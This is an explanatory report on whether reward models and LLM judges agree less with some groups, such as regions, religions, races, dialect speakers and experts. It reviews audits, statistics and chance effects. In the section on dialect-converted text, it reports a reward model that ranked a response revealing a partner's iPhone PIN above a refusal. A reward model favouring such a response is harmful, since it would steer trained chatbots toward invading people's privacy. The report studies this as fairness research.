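# Do reward models and LLM judges predict some groups' preferences worse than others?

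## What do reward models and LLM judges predict, and for whom?

Reward models and LLM judges are programs that predict which responses people would prefer. Developers use them to train and test AI systems because a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, can produce far more responses than human raters could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human opinions and use these programs to estimate what people would think of other responses. A reward model gives each response a number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate or compare responses in place of a human rater. Because people's preferences differ, these predictions can be more accurate for one group of users than for another. Psychologists have studied a similar problem with exams since the 1960s. They ask whether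 a score predicts later performance equally well for everyone, and whether it means the same thing for everyone. Most of their vocabulary also applies to reward models, with one large adjustment.

### How a reward model is trained

Reward models are trained on choices in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In the usual method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small layer to an existing language model so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response together. They then train the model to give the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one.

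The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call the reward of one response minus the reward of the other response to the same prompt the reward margin. The probability that a person picks the first response is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)).

Suppose someone asks for help with a cover letter, and the reward model scores response A at 2.3 and response B at 1.2. The margin is 1.1 and exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so P is 1/1.33, or about 0.75. The model predicts that three people in four would pick A. A margin of zero gives 0.5, and −1.1 gives 0.25.

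During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the penalty is 0.29 when the person picked A and 1.39 when they picked B. When they picked B, the gradient with respect to the reward difference is also three times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It cautions that the formula is a local approximation and does not imply that human values are really one number.

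Two features of the formula matter for questions about groups. First, it uses only the margin between the two rewards. Rewards of 102.3 and 101.2 would have given the same 0.75, so training never fixes a common scale across prompts. A reward of 2.3 for a cover letter and 1.2 for a recipe does not mean that the cover letter is better. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes this lack of a common scale central to its method.

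The formula also has no term for who made each choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. In the cover letter example, 90% of the choices might come from a group that picks A 80% of the time and 10% from a group that picks A 30% of the time. The pooled share for A is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, which gives the same margin of 1.1 as before. The model's ranking of A over B matches 80% of the choices in the large group and 30% in the small one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as a problem of social choice, because pooling comparisons from many people yields one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how, and there is no neutral "human preference" for it to recover.

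### How an LLM judge differs

An LLM judge needs only a prompt, with no training on human choices. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the language model to act as an impartial judge of two responses, consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, disregard their length and order, briefly explain its comparison, and then output a letter for the winner or for a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes this pairwise format from two others, scoring a single response and ranking a list. Scoring two responses separately gives a difference that can serve as a reward margin, while a letter alone doesn't show how close the comparison was.

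For a reward model, one can at least ask who made the choices in the training data. An LLM judge's standard comes from its instructions and whatever its developer did to the underlying language model, and it may not represent any identifiable group of people. Finding out whose preferences the judge predicts requires comparing its judgments with people's.

Developers use reward models mostly in training. The model being trained writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several responses. LLM judges were first used for evaluation, in benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Lambert notes that many developers later began using them instead of reward models to create preference data for training. Judges still tend to score lower than purpose-built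 reward models on benchmarks designed to test reward models. In training, a skew towards one group's taste can carry over into the behaviour of a model that everyone uses, and in evaluation it can change which of two models scores higher.

### What one agreement rate hides

The standard measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which the model prefers the response that the person preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) calculated this rate for each group in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They turned each user's scores for several responses into pairs, then found the share of each group's pairs that the reward model and the user ranked the same way. The difference between two groups' rates is the agreement gap.

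Without a breakdown by group, a large gap can be hard to see in the overall agreement rate. If 90% of the pairs come from a group with 75% agreement and 10% from a group with 60%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 60 = 73.5%. That is only 1.5 points below the larger group's rate, because the 15-point gap is multiplied by the smaller group's 10% share. If the model did no better than a coin toss for the smaller group, the overall rate would still be 72.5%. The overall rate can even rise while agreement with the smaller group falls. If a new version reaches 77% in the larger group and drops to 50% in the smaller one, its overall rate is 74.3%, and a developer who compares versions on that number would adopt it.

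Published figures for judges are ambiguous in the same way. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental hygiene coach, cites the finding that strong judges exceeded 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks, but notes that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise. The 80% figure therefore measures agreement with the particular people who did the rating. Averaging ratings causes a worse problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a judge that matches the aggregate label may diverge from every group. For example, if half the raters give a joke 1 out of 5 for offensiveness and the other half give it 5, a judge that gives it 3 matches the mean but disagrees with every rater.

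Lower agreement with one group still doesn't prove that the model is worse for that group. If the true probability for every pair were 0.75, a model that predicted this exactly would agree with people 75% of the time, and no model could do better. A group whose members choose less consistently, or who compared closer pairs, will show lower agreement even under a perfect model. Distinguishing these cases from a worse model requires looking at the size of the margins as well as their sign, as the regression test does.

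### Three claims about bias

Calling a reward model biased against a group can mean that its scores agree less with the choices of the group's members, that it gives lower scores to text by or about the group, or that it changes a score when the prompt names the group. Only the first meaning concerns how well the model predicts preferences, and each needs different evidence.

Testing whether a model agrees less with some groups requires comparing its predictions with the choices of real people whose group is recorded. Li and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which over 1,500 participants worldwide reported nine attributes, such as age, religion and location, and scored responses from language models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used a measure similar to the agreement rate, converting the rewards for the possible answers to a survey question into a distribution and calculating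 its distance from the distribution of each group's answers. Audits of this kind find gaps of varying size.

Reward models can give a group's text lower scores in tests that don't record any group member's choices. Li and colleagues also ran a test of this sort, in which language models such as GPT-4o answered controversial questions as if they belonged to each group, and reward models scored the answers. The test therefore measured how reward models score imitations of each group. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models penalise African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found mixed results when it tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both standard and African American English. Eight of the ten had an average gap distinguishable from zero, but the gaps were small (at most a quarter of a standard deviation) and changed direction by task, favouring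 standard English on algorithm problems and African American English on logic and planning.

Even those small gaps need careful interpretation, because Elle varied the dialect of the question and held the answer fixed. Bradley-Terry training does not put rewards for different prompts on a common scale. A second test in *The Dialect Tax* avoids this problem by scoring single words as responses to one fixed prompt. In that test, words found only in dialect texts received higher rewards than words found only in standard texts.

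A model can score a group's text lower without predicting the group's choices any worse. For example, a reward model might deduct half a point from every response in African American English. When both responses being compared are in standard English, the deduction changes neither the difference between their scores nor the model's agreement with any user. When one is in African American English, the effect depends on which response users prefer. If Black users mostly preferred a chatbot that answers in standard English, the deduction would raise the model's agreement with them. A model that doesn't react to dialect at all can still agree less with a group simply because the group's members like shorter answers.

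A reward model's sensitivity to a group named in the prompt is separate from how well it predicts that group's preferences. Demir and colleagues scored the same responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic word and found rewards about 0.24 higher when the prompt said white or male than when it said black or female. This shift is the same for every response, so it cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt. Each response also scored higher, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, with the version of the prompt that the language model wrote it for. This bonus remains in the comparison and gives the model being trained an incentive to tailor its answers to the named group.

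Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put the identity statement in the response instead. One of their reward models, trained on votes from a legal advice forum, scored a text beginning "I am a woman" above the same text beginning "I am a man" in about 90% of comparisons. The model's agreement with the forum's original voters fell by about nine percentage points, from 79%, when the researchers added the male statement to the response people had preferred and the female statement to the other response. The experiment did not measure the preferences of women or men as groups.

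A changed score can also be correct. For example, the right answer to a request for notable filmmakers depends on whether the user asked for women or men. Demir and colleagues classed 379 of their 2,582 prompt pairs as cases where the attribute changes what a correct answer contains. If two groups want different things, a reward model that ignores group membership may predict both groups' preferences worse than one that accounts for it.

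### The terms of testing, and where the analogy breaks

With the claim narrowed to prediction, the language of exams fits quite well.

| Term | In an exam | For a reward model or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The applicant's mark | The reward margin, or the judge's verdict or score difference |
| Criterion | Later grades | A person's choice or rating |
| Reference group | The applicants who serve as the baseline | The users who serve as the baseline |
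| Focal group | The applicants whose treatment is under examination | The users whose treatment is under examination |
| Reliability | The share of variance in marks that is not random error | The same share in the model's scores and, separately, in people's ratings |

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that a reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variance in a judge's scores reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. A highly reliable judge doesn't necessarily agree with anyone. *Screening LLM Judges* describes two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters. The human judgments used as the criterion can also be unreliable, especially if each person judges each pair only once, perhaps in a hurry.

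*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a different mapping, in which the language model under evaluation is the examinee, the prompt is the item, and the judge is a rater that may be severe or lenient. This mapping suits the question of which language model is best, but it doesn't represent the users whose preferences are being predicted.

Reward models differ from exams mainly in what they score. An exam scores the group's members, and each applicant's mark can later be compared with their grades. A reward model scores responses, and the members supply only the criterion. Because users have no rewards of their own, a study of agreement cannot find that the focal group scores lower, which is the finding that started most arguments about exams. Researchers can also have two groups judge the same pair of responses, an advantage exam researchers never had. The predictor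 is then identical for both groups, so any difference in the criterion comes from the people. In datasets such as PRISM, part of this advantage is lost because participants held their own conversations and so judged different responses. The comparison with exams holds fully only when the members wrote the text being scored, as when an LLM judge grades students' essays.

The rest of the inquiry uses two ideas from testing, differential prediction and measurement invariance. Differential prediction occurs when the regression of a criterion on a predictor has a different slope, intercept or both in different groups. Here the predictor is the reward margin and the criterion is the person's choice, so the same margin can correspond to different probabilities of choosing a response in different groups. Measurement invariance holds when people or responses with the same true level of what is being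 measured have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes this condition as necessary for any valid comparison of measurements between populations.

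## What have audits of reward models found?

Reward models agree with some groups of people more often than with others, usually by a few percentage points. The largest published gaps are between religious groups, but these gaps are also among the least certain because some of the groups contain only three to six people.

The early evidence was indirect. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared language models before and after preference training and found that the training had changed performance unevenly across parts of the world, according to Li and colleagues. Because such changes can come from the reward model or from another part of the training, later researchers scored reward models directly.

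### The PRISM audit

Li and colleagues took the ratings for their audit from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023 the PRISM team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples designed to match the census in the UK and the US. All of them filled in a survey, and nearly 1,400 went on to talk to chatbots. The team asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial in their community or country.

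PRISM participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, responded to the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses per turn for the participant to rate. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings. An audit based on PRISM will therefore mostly miss gaps caused by one group preferring shorter responses than another.

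Li and colleagues ran nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on these conversations and measured how often each model ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the participant. For example, if a participant rates four responses 80, 65, 40 and 20, there are six pairs. A model that scores the second response above the first but otherwise keeps the participant's order agrees on five of them. A group's agreement rate pools the pairs from all its members, so participants who talked more count for more. The main measure for an attribute such as religion is the max–min gap, which is the largest difference in agreement rate between any two groups.

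Gaps between religious groups were the largest, from 7.8 to 16.1 points depending on the reward model. Gaps by location ran from 2.7 to 8.1 points and gaps by gender from 0.8 to 5.6. Li and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test for each attribute to check whether agreement depended on the group. They concluded that reward models generally treat groups unequally, especially by location, ethnicity and religion.

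A large gap between groups doesn't always come with a small p-value. The reward model RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B has a religion gap of 10.1 points with a p-value of 0.22, which is no evidence of a difference. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 has nearly the same gap, 10.0 points, but its p-value is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is probably because the test gives large groups more influence, while the gap depends only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. Those tend to be small groups, whose rates are noisy.

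### How large a gap would chance produce?

Suppose a reward model agrees with each of ten groups 65% of the time, and an audit collects 400 independent pairs from each group. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 400), or 2.4 points. If the audit covered only two groups, sampling error alone would produce an expected gap of 2.7 points (1.13 standard errors). With ten groups, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 7.3 points (3.08 standard errors), and one such audit in twenty would report a gap of 10.7 points or more.

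PRISM's religious groups are much less equal in size than this. Li and colleagues count 711 non-religious participants and 458 Christians, but only six followers of folk religions, five Hindus and three Sikhs. The three Sikhs supplied roughly 140 pairs, so their agreement rate alone has a standard error of about 4 points.

The table compares the published gaps with the gap that chance alone would produce. The chance column uses the calculation above with each group's approximate number of pairs, estimated from the interaction and response counts that Li and colleagues list. The calculation assumes 65% agreement in every group and independent pairs. Li and colleagues' statistical comparisons exclude Oceania, which had one participant, and answers such as "prefer not to say".

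| Attribute | Groups | People in smallest group | Gap across nine reward models (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) | Models with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 7 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 4 | 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 2 | 8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 5 | 2 |
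| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 1 | 8 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 | 2 | 8 |

Chance could fully explain the education gaps. Most of the religion gaps are larger than chance would predict, but not by much, with a median of 10.1 points against an expected 7. The location and age gaps look more reliable. The median gap is 5.8 points for location, more than twice what chance would predict, and 4.4 points for age, more than three times what chance would predict. Both attributes divide the participants into groups of at least 43 people.

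### Repeated judgements and different prompts

The figures in the chance column are too low, because pairs from the same person are not independent. Each participant contributed about 45 pairs on average. Four ratings can produce up to six pairs, so one careless rating can change three of them. People also differ in how predictable they are. If differences between people accounted for only 2% of the variance in agreement, the standard correction would be 1 + (45 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.88, and the data would carry about as much information as half as many independent pairs. The gaps expected by chance would then grow by more than a third, to about 10 points for religion, 3 for location and 2 for age, and the typical religion gap would be no larger than chance would produce.

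The chi-squared test has the same weakness. It runs on pooled pairs, and Li and colleagues describe no adjustment for repeated judgements by one person, although Kirk and colleagues made one in their own analysis of which topics people chose. Without such an adjustment, p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 mean little. The location results are much stronger, with p below 0.00001 for eight of the nine reward models, and would probably remain significant after adjustment. Some p-values for religion are also very small, so real differences between the larger religious groups are likely, but the max–min gap is a poor measure of their size.

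All nine reward models were tested on the same participants, so their results aren't independent confirmations of the gap. A few unusual people in a small group could widen it for every model.

The groups also judged different material. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some topics were more common among some groups, although people of many backgrounds contributed to every topic. A reward model might predict choices about recipes better than choices about abortion. A group that asked about abortion more often would then have a lower agreement rate, even if the model predicted every group equally well on each topic. The pooled rates don't show whether a gap between groups comes from this difference in topics or from the model predicting some groups' choices worse on the same topic.

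Some groups may also have judged pairs that were closer in quality than those other groups judged. In later turns, participants compared responses from the same chatbot, which tend to be more alike than responses from different chatbots, and Kirk and colleagues found smaller rating differences in those turns. The proportion of these pairs varies a little between groups. A fairer comparison would match groups on topic and turn, or show the same pairs to everyone.

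Li and colleagues looked for confirmation in a second dataset, CIVICS, which collects statements about civic values from governments and other institutions. Among the English statements, Italy's had the highest mean reward (2.24), followed by Germany's (1.83) and France's (1.68), while Canada's averaged 0.70 and Australia's 0.65. They took this as support for the geographic differences in PRISM. However, the comparison tests whether reward models give lower scores to text from some countries, and it includes no data on anyone's preferences. The scores may also differ because the countries' institutions wrote about different subjects in different styles.

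The CIVICS results also fit poorly with Li and colleagues' test of imitated answers. In that test, answers written for Northern America had the second-highest mean reward of ten locations, just behind those for the US, but in CIVICS, Canada came second from last.

### Matching survey answers

Elle compared rewards with people's opinions instead of their ratings of chatbot responses. The main dataset, OpinionQA, contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Elle had seven reward models score every possible answer to each question, then converted each model's scores into shares. An answer's share was exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers to that question. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The alignment score is one minus the scaled distance between the model's shares and the group's shares, so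 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. Elle also applied the method to PRISM, where alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across reward models. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models on OpinionQA, where the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were near the bottom. On PRISM the order was less stable, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.66 depending on the attribute.

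The measure itself could partly explain why the order of groups is similar across models. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a question equally, giving each a 50% share. A group that splits 55 to 45 gets an alignment score of 0.95, and a group that splits 90 to 10 gets 0.60. The model favors neither answer, but it appears to represent the more evenly divided group much better. People with extreme political views probably agree with one another more than moderates do on political questions, so they would rank low for any reward model whose rewards are close together.

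Using Elle's test as evidence about preferences also requires assuming that people prefer responses that express their own opinion. But someone who opposes a policy may still want a chatbot to set out both sides.

### Scoring the text of a group

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, defined groups by academic field. They collected 2,000 abstracts from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and turned each paper's title into a request to write its abstract. Eight reward models then scored the real abstracts as responses. The researchers argued that a fair model should give every field the same average reward, since experts had written all the abstracts.

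None of the models gave every field the same average reward. Depending on the model, the difference in averages was statistically significant for 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of fields. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences become significant, so the share of variance is more informative. The published test statistics imply that the field accounts for about 3% of the variance in rewards for the most even model and 18% for the least even.

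These differences are weak evidence about preferences, because each abstract responds to a different prompt and rewards for different prompts aren't on a common scale. Song and colleagues tested how reward models score text from different professions, but had no data on what physicists or economists would choose.

They also reported that reward models with higher benchmark scores are fairer. This conclusion relies on dividing the largest difference between fields by the model's average reward, a ratio that changes if a constant is added to every reward, even though the model's choices stay the same. For example, if two fields average 2 and 1, the difference is 67% of the overall mean, but adding 100 to every reward reduces it to about 1%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top model on the benchmark, had a difference of only 12% by this measure. But field accounts for 16% of the variance in its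 rewards, the second-highest share of the eight models, and adding a constant does not change that share.

*Rejected Dialects* has a stronger design because it changes the dialect but keeps the content the same. It took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse response. It used grammar and spelling rules to convert all the text into African American Language, then checked how often 17 reward models still scored the better response higher. Accuracy fell for every model, by 1 to 7 points (4 on average), and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the text was in standard English, the reward model scored a refusal higher, but after the conversion it gave the higher score to a response that provided a PIN.

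The result shows that reward models become less accurate when the dialect changes, but it leaves open how well they predict what speakers of the dialect prefer. The test included no judgments from Black users. The researchers reused the labels for better and worse from the original text, and some of those labels came from pairing a strong language model with a weak one, without a human choice.

The researchers also compared each text with its counterpart in the other dialect. On the converted RewardBench responses, all 17 reward models scored standard English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On social media posts and other texts written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The results may differ between the datasets because the human texts had no prompts and did not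 resemble chatbot responses. Some of the penalty on the converted responses may also be for awkward text. In the study that introduced the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated converted text 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

When the prompt was in African American Language, the reward models still gave higher scores to responses in standard English. It is uncertain whether this goes against users' wishes. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

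### Describing the user or the preference

If a reward model matches a group poorly, a developer might try naming the group in the prompt. Elle tested three ways to do this: a short self-description (such as a statement that the user was born female), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the attribute with its answer filled in. The effects on alignment were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.09, 0.15 and 0.06, where 0.1 conventionally counts as small. Most reward models matched the target group better without the added text.

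*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead describes the preference itself. Its test uses 1,097 sets of four responses to the same task, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that made it the best choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suited a short, formal response, while a request to explain the term at a safety workshop for teenagers suited a long, casual one.

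The best of 24 reward models, a group that included prompted language models, picked the right response from a pair 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best result for picking the right response from all four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing. Many models also changed their rankings when the prompt was reworded. The reward model with the best accuracy on pairs gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a large language model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank the four responses, was almost as accurate on pairs but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time.

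*RMGAP* has no demographic groups and no human choices, since language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so it can't show that reward models predict any group's preferences worse. But it suggests that users whose tastes differ from the average can't rely on stating them in the prompt, because even the best reward model was wrong on three in ten pairs when the prompt described what the user wanted. Reward models may respond better to a described preference than to a named identity, but Elle tested older models on different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

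### The size and direction of the gaps

The best estimate of the gap between the regions with the highest and lowest agreement is about five points, slightly below the median of 5.8 because chance inflates any maximum. Five points is a modest share of all pairs but a larger share of a reward model's advantage over a coin toss. If the model agrees with one region 65% of the time and with another 60%, that advantage falls by a third, from 15 points to 10. Agreement differs less between men and women. For four of the nine reward models in Li and colleagues' audit, no two gender groups differed by more than two points.

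The size of the gap also depends on the reward model. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b started from the same language model but were trained on different preference data, and their location gaps are 8.1 and 5.1 points. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, though they note that differences in training data could explain this. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest age gap of those they tested but the largest religion gap.

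It is much less certain which groups are worse off. The max–min gap is an absolute difference, so two reward models could have the same gap but opposite groups at the bottom. Elle's ranking does order the groups, with less educated Americans near the top, but it concerns survey opinions and was less consistent on PRISM. The most uniform result is that all 17 reward models were less accurate on African American Language. However, accuracy was measured using labels from the standard English originals, and no one asked speakers of the dialect which of the converted responses they preferred.

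## Do LLM judges agree with some groups more than others?

LLM judges also agree with some groups more than with others. The clearest demographic result is that they match White raters more closely than Black raters, though the size of the gap is uncertain. They may also agree less with experts than with crowdworkers, by a gap about as large as the one between regions for reward models. In education, testing bodies already check automated essay scorers for differences between groups and limit how large those differences can be.

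### Whose ratings does a judge match?

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested 23 open-weight language models from five families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and 12 were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow instructions. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of workplace emails on five-point scales. Each text also had about six human ratings, drawn from 971 people who reported their gender, age, race and education.

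The researchers compared each model with a group's whole distribution of ratings, because groups that rate a comment differently can still have the same average. For example, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5. The researchers used an alignment score like Elle's, which is 1 minus a distance. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to reproduce the group's ratings, multiplied by the number of steps it would move and divided by four, the most steps possible. A judge that reproduced the men's ratings exactly would score 1 for the men and 0.75 for the women.

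With no demographic information in the prompt, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.047 higher on average for White raters than for Black raters. That difference is equivalent to moving 19% of the probability by one step. For base models, the difference was 0.089. Scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

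Part of the racial gap comes from how many raters each group had per text. Suppose a judge correctly predicts that half of a group would choose 2 and half would choose 3. If two members rated the text, and one chose 2 and the other chose 3, the judge scores 1. If only one member rated it, the same judge scores 0.875. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, so the researchers kept one random rating per group for each text and recalculated the gaps. Most of the base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed direction. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for every model. The order is therefore credible for the kind of model that developers use as a judge, but 0.047 probably overestimates the gap.

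The education group that models matched most closely depended on the task. Averaged over all three tasks, every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated raters. This held on politeness for all 12 instruction-tuned models, but on offensiveness nine of the 12 were closest to raters with a high school education or less. The pattern by race was more consistent across tasks. All 12 were closer to White than to Black raters on politeness and intimacy, and nine were on offensiveness.

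These ratings describe properties of a text, not choices between two chatbot responses. A judge that is wrong about what a group finds offensive would probably also mispredict some of the group members' choices, but the experiment did not measure that.

### Telling the judge whose view to take

A developer might try to close the gap by telling the judge which group to represent. Elle found that this did little for reward models. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested it on LLM judges by measuring their alignment with a group before and after adding a profile to the prompt, such as a statement that the judge is White or 35 to 39 years old.

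For instruction-tuned models, the average effect of profiles on alignment was close to zero, but it differed between groups. Profiles slightly improved alignment with White raters and men, and reduced it with Black raters (by 0.033), Asian raters and women. The losses were largest on offensiveness, where alignment fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 each for Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, no minority profile reduced alignment.

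The table shows the results for offensiveness ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. The second column is the difference between the group's average rating and the average across all raters. The third is how much the profile changed the ratings of instruction-tuned judges.

| Group | Real difference from all raters | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
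| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, yet the profile made the judges' ratings noticeably higher. Black raters did find the comments more offensive than average, but the profile exaggerated the difference by about half. This exaggeration can't fully explain the loss of alignment, because a judge that started at the overall average would have moved closer to Black raters, from 0.052 below them to 0.028 above. Since alignment fell by almost as much as the ratings rose, the judges probably rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did even without the profile.

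Without a profile, the judges rated politeness lower than people did, averaging 0.38 against 0.58. Almost any profile that raised the judges' ratings therefore improved alignment, whether or not the group itself gave higher ratings. The Asian profile raised them by 0.029, although Asian raters gave below-average ratings. Only five of 11 profiles moved the judges' ratings in the same direction as the group's difference from the average.

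Profiles improved base models' average alignment with every group, so instruction tuning is a plausible source of the losses. Rewording the profile as an interview answer made the results for instruction-tuned models worse, with lower alignment for all 16 groups. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones did.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Groups can also differ in expertise. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha had three open-weight LLM judges assess a sample of 2,500 comparisons, with the responses shown in both orders, then measured how often each judge's verdict matched the crowdworkers' majority verdict and the experts' majority verdict.

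All three judges agreed less with the experts than with the crowd. On comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the gaps were 6.9 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 5.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. On these comparisons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched 47% of expert labels and 54% of crowd labels. Rates can fall below 50% because a label can also be a tie. The main analysis, which Jha had committed to in advance, covered all comparisons. It found smaller gaps of 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals reached zero.

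The larger figures are close to the median gap of 5.8 points between regions in Li and colleagues' audit of reward models. But that gap was the largest among nine groups, while Jha compared only two, and comparing more groups makes the largest gap bigger by chance. Jha recommends reporting who the raters were with any agreement figure.

LLM judges might agree less with experts only because the experts' labels are less consistent. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha first favoured this explanation but withdrew it because it implies that the most consistent judge should show the largest gap, and that judge showed the smallest. This result is weak evidence against the explanation, since there were only three judges and the confidence intervals overlapped.

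The judges' inconsistency was larger than any of these gaps. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons. In another test, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of comparisons when only the output format changed.

### Why the model rankings stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six language models in MultiPref by how often experts preferred their responses, and again by how often crowdworkers did. The two rankings were identical. But even on comparisons where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

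The rankings held because opposite choices largely cancel out in an average. Suppose the experts prefer a model's response in five comparisons where the crowdworkers prefer its rival's, and the reverse is true in four others. If we switch from experts to crowdworkers, nine judgments change, but the model loses only one win overall. In MultiPref, the switch changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points.

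Two neighbours in the ranking swap places only if the difference between their changes exceeds the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so most were too wide to make a swap likely, but the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated probability of this rises to 86%, and with twenty to almost 100%. A ranking of six models is therefore poor evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

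### Judges that vary less than people

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 language models and 500 people for numerical answers to 25 legal questions, such as how many weeks a defendant should wait for a trial. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal.

On individual questions, the models were rarely closer to one demographic group than another, mainly because the groups differed significantly on only three questions. All six model families were closer to people with a bachelor's degree on attorneys' fees, and four were closer to men on interest rates. On the third question, the price of a permit for a demonstration, the models weren't reliably closer to men or women.

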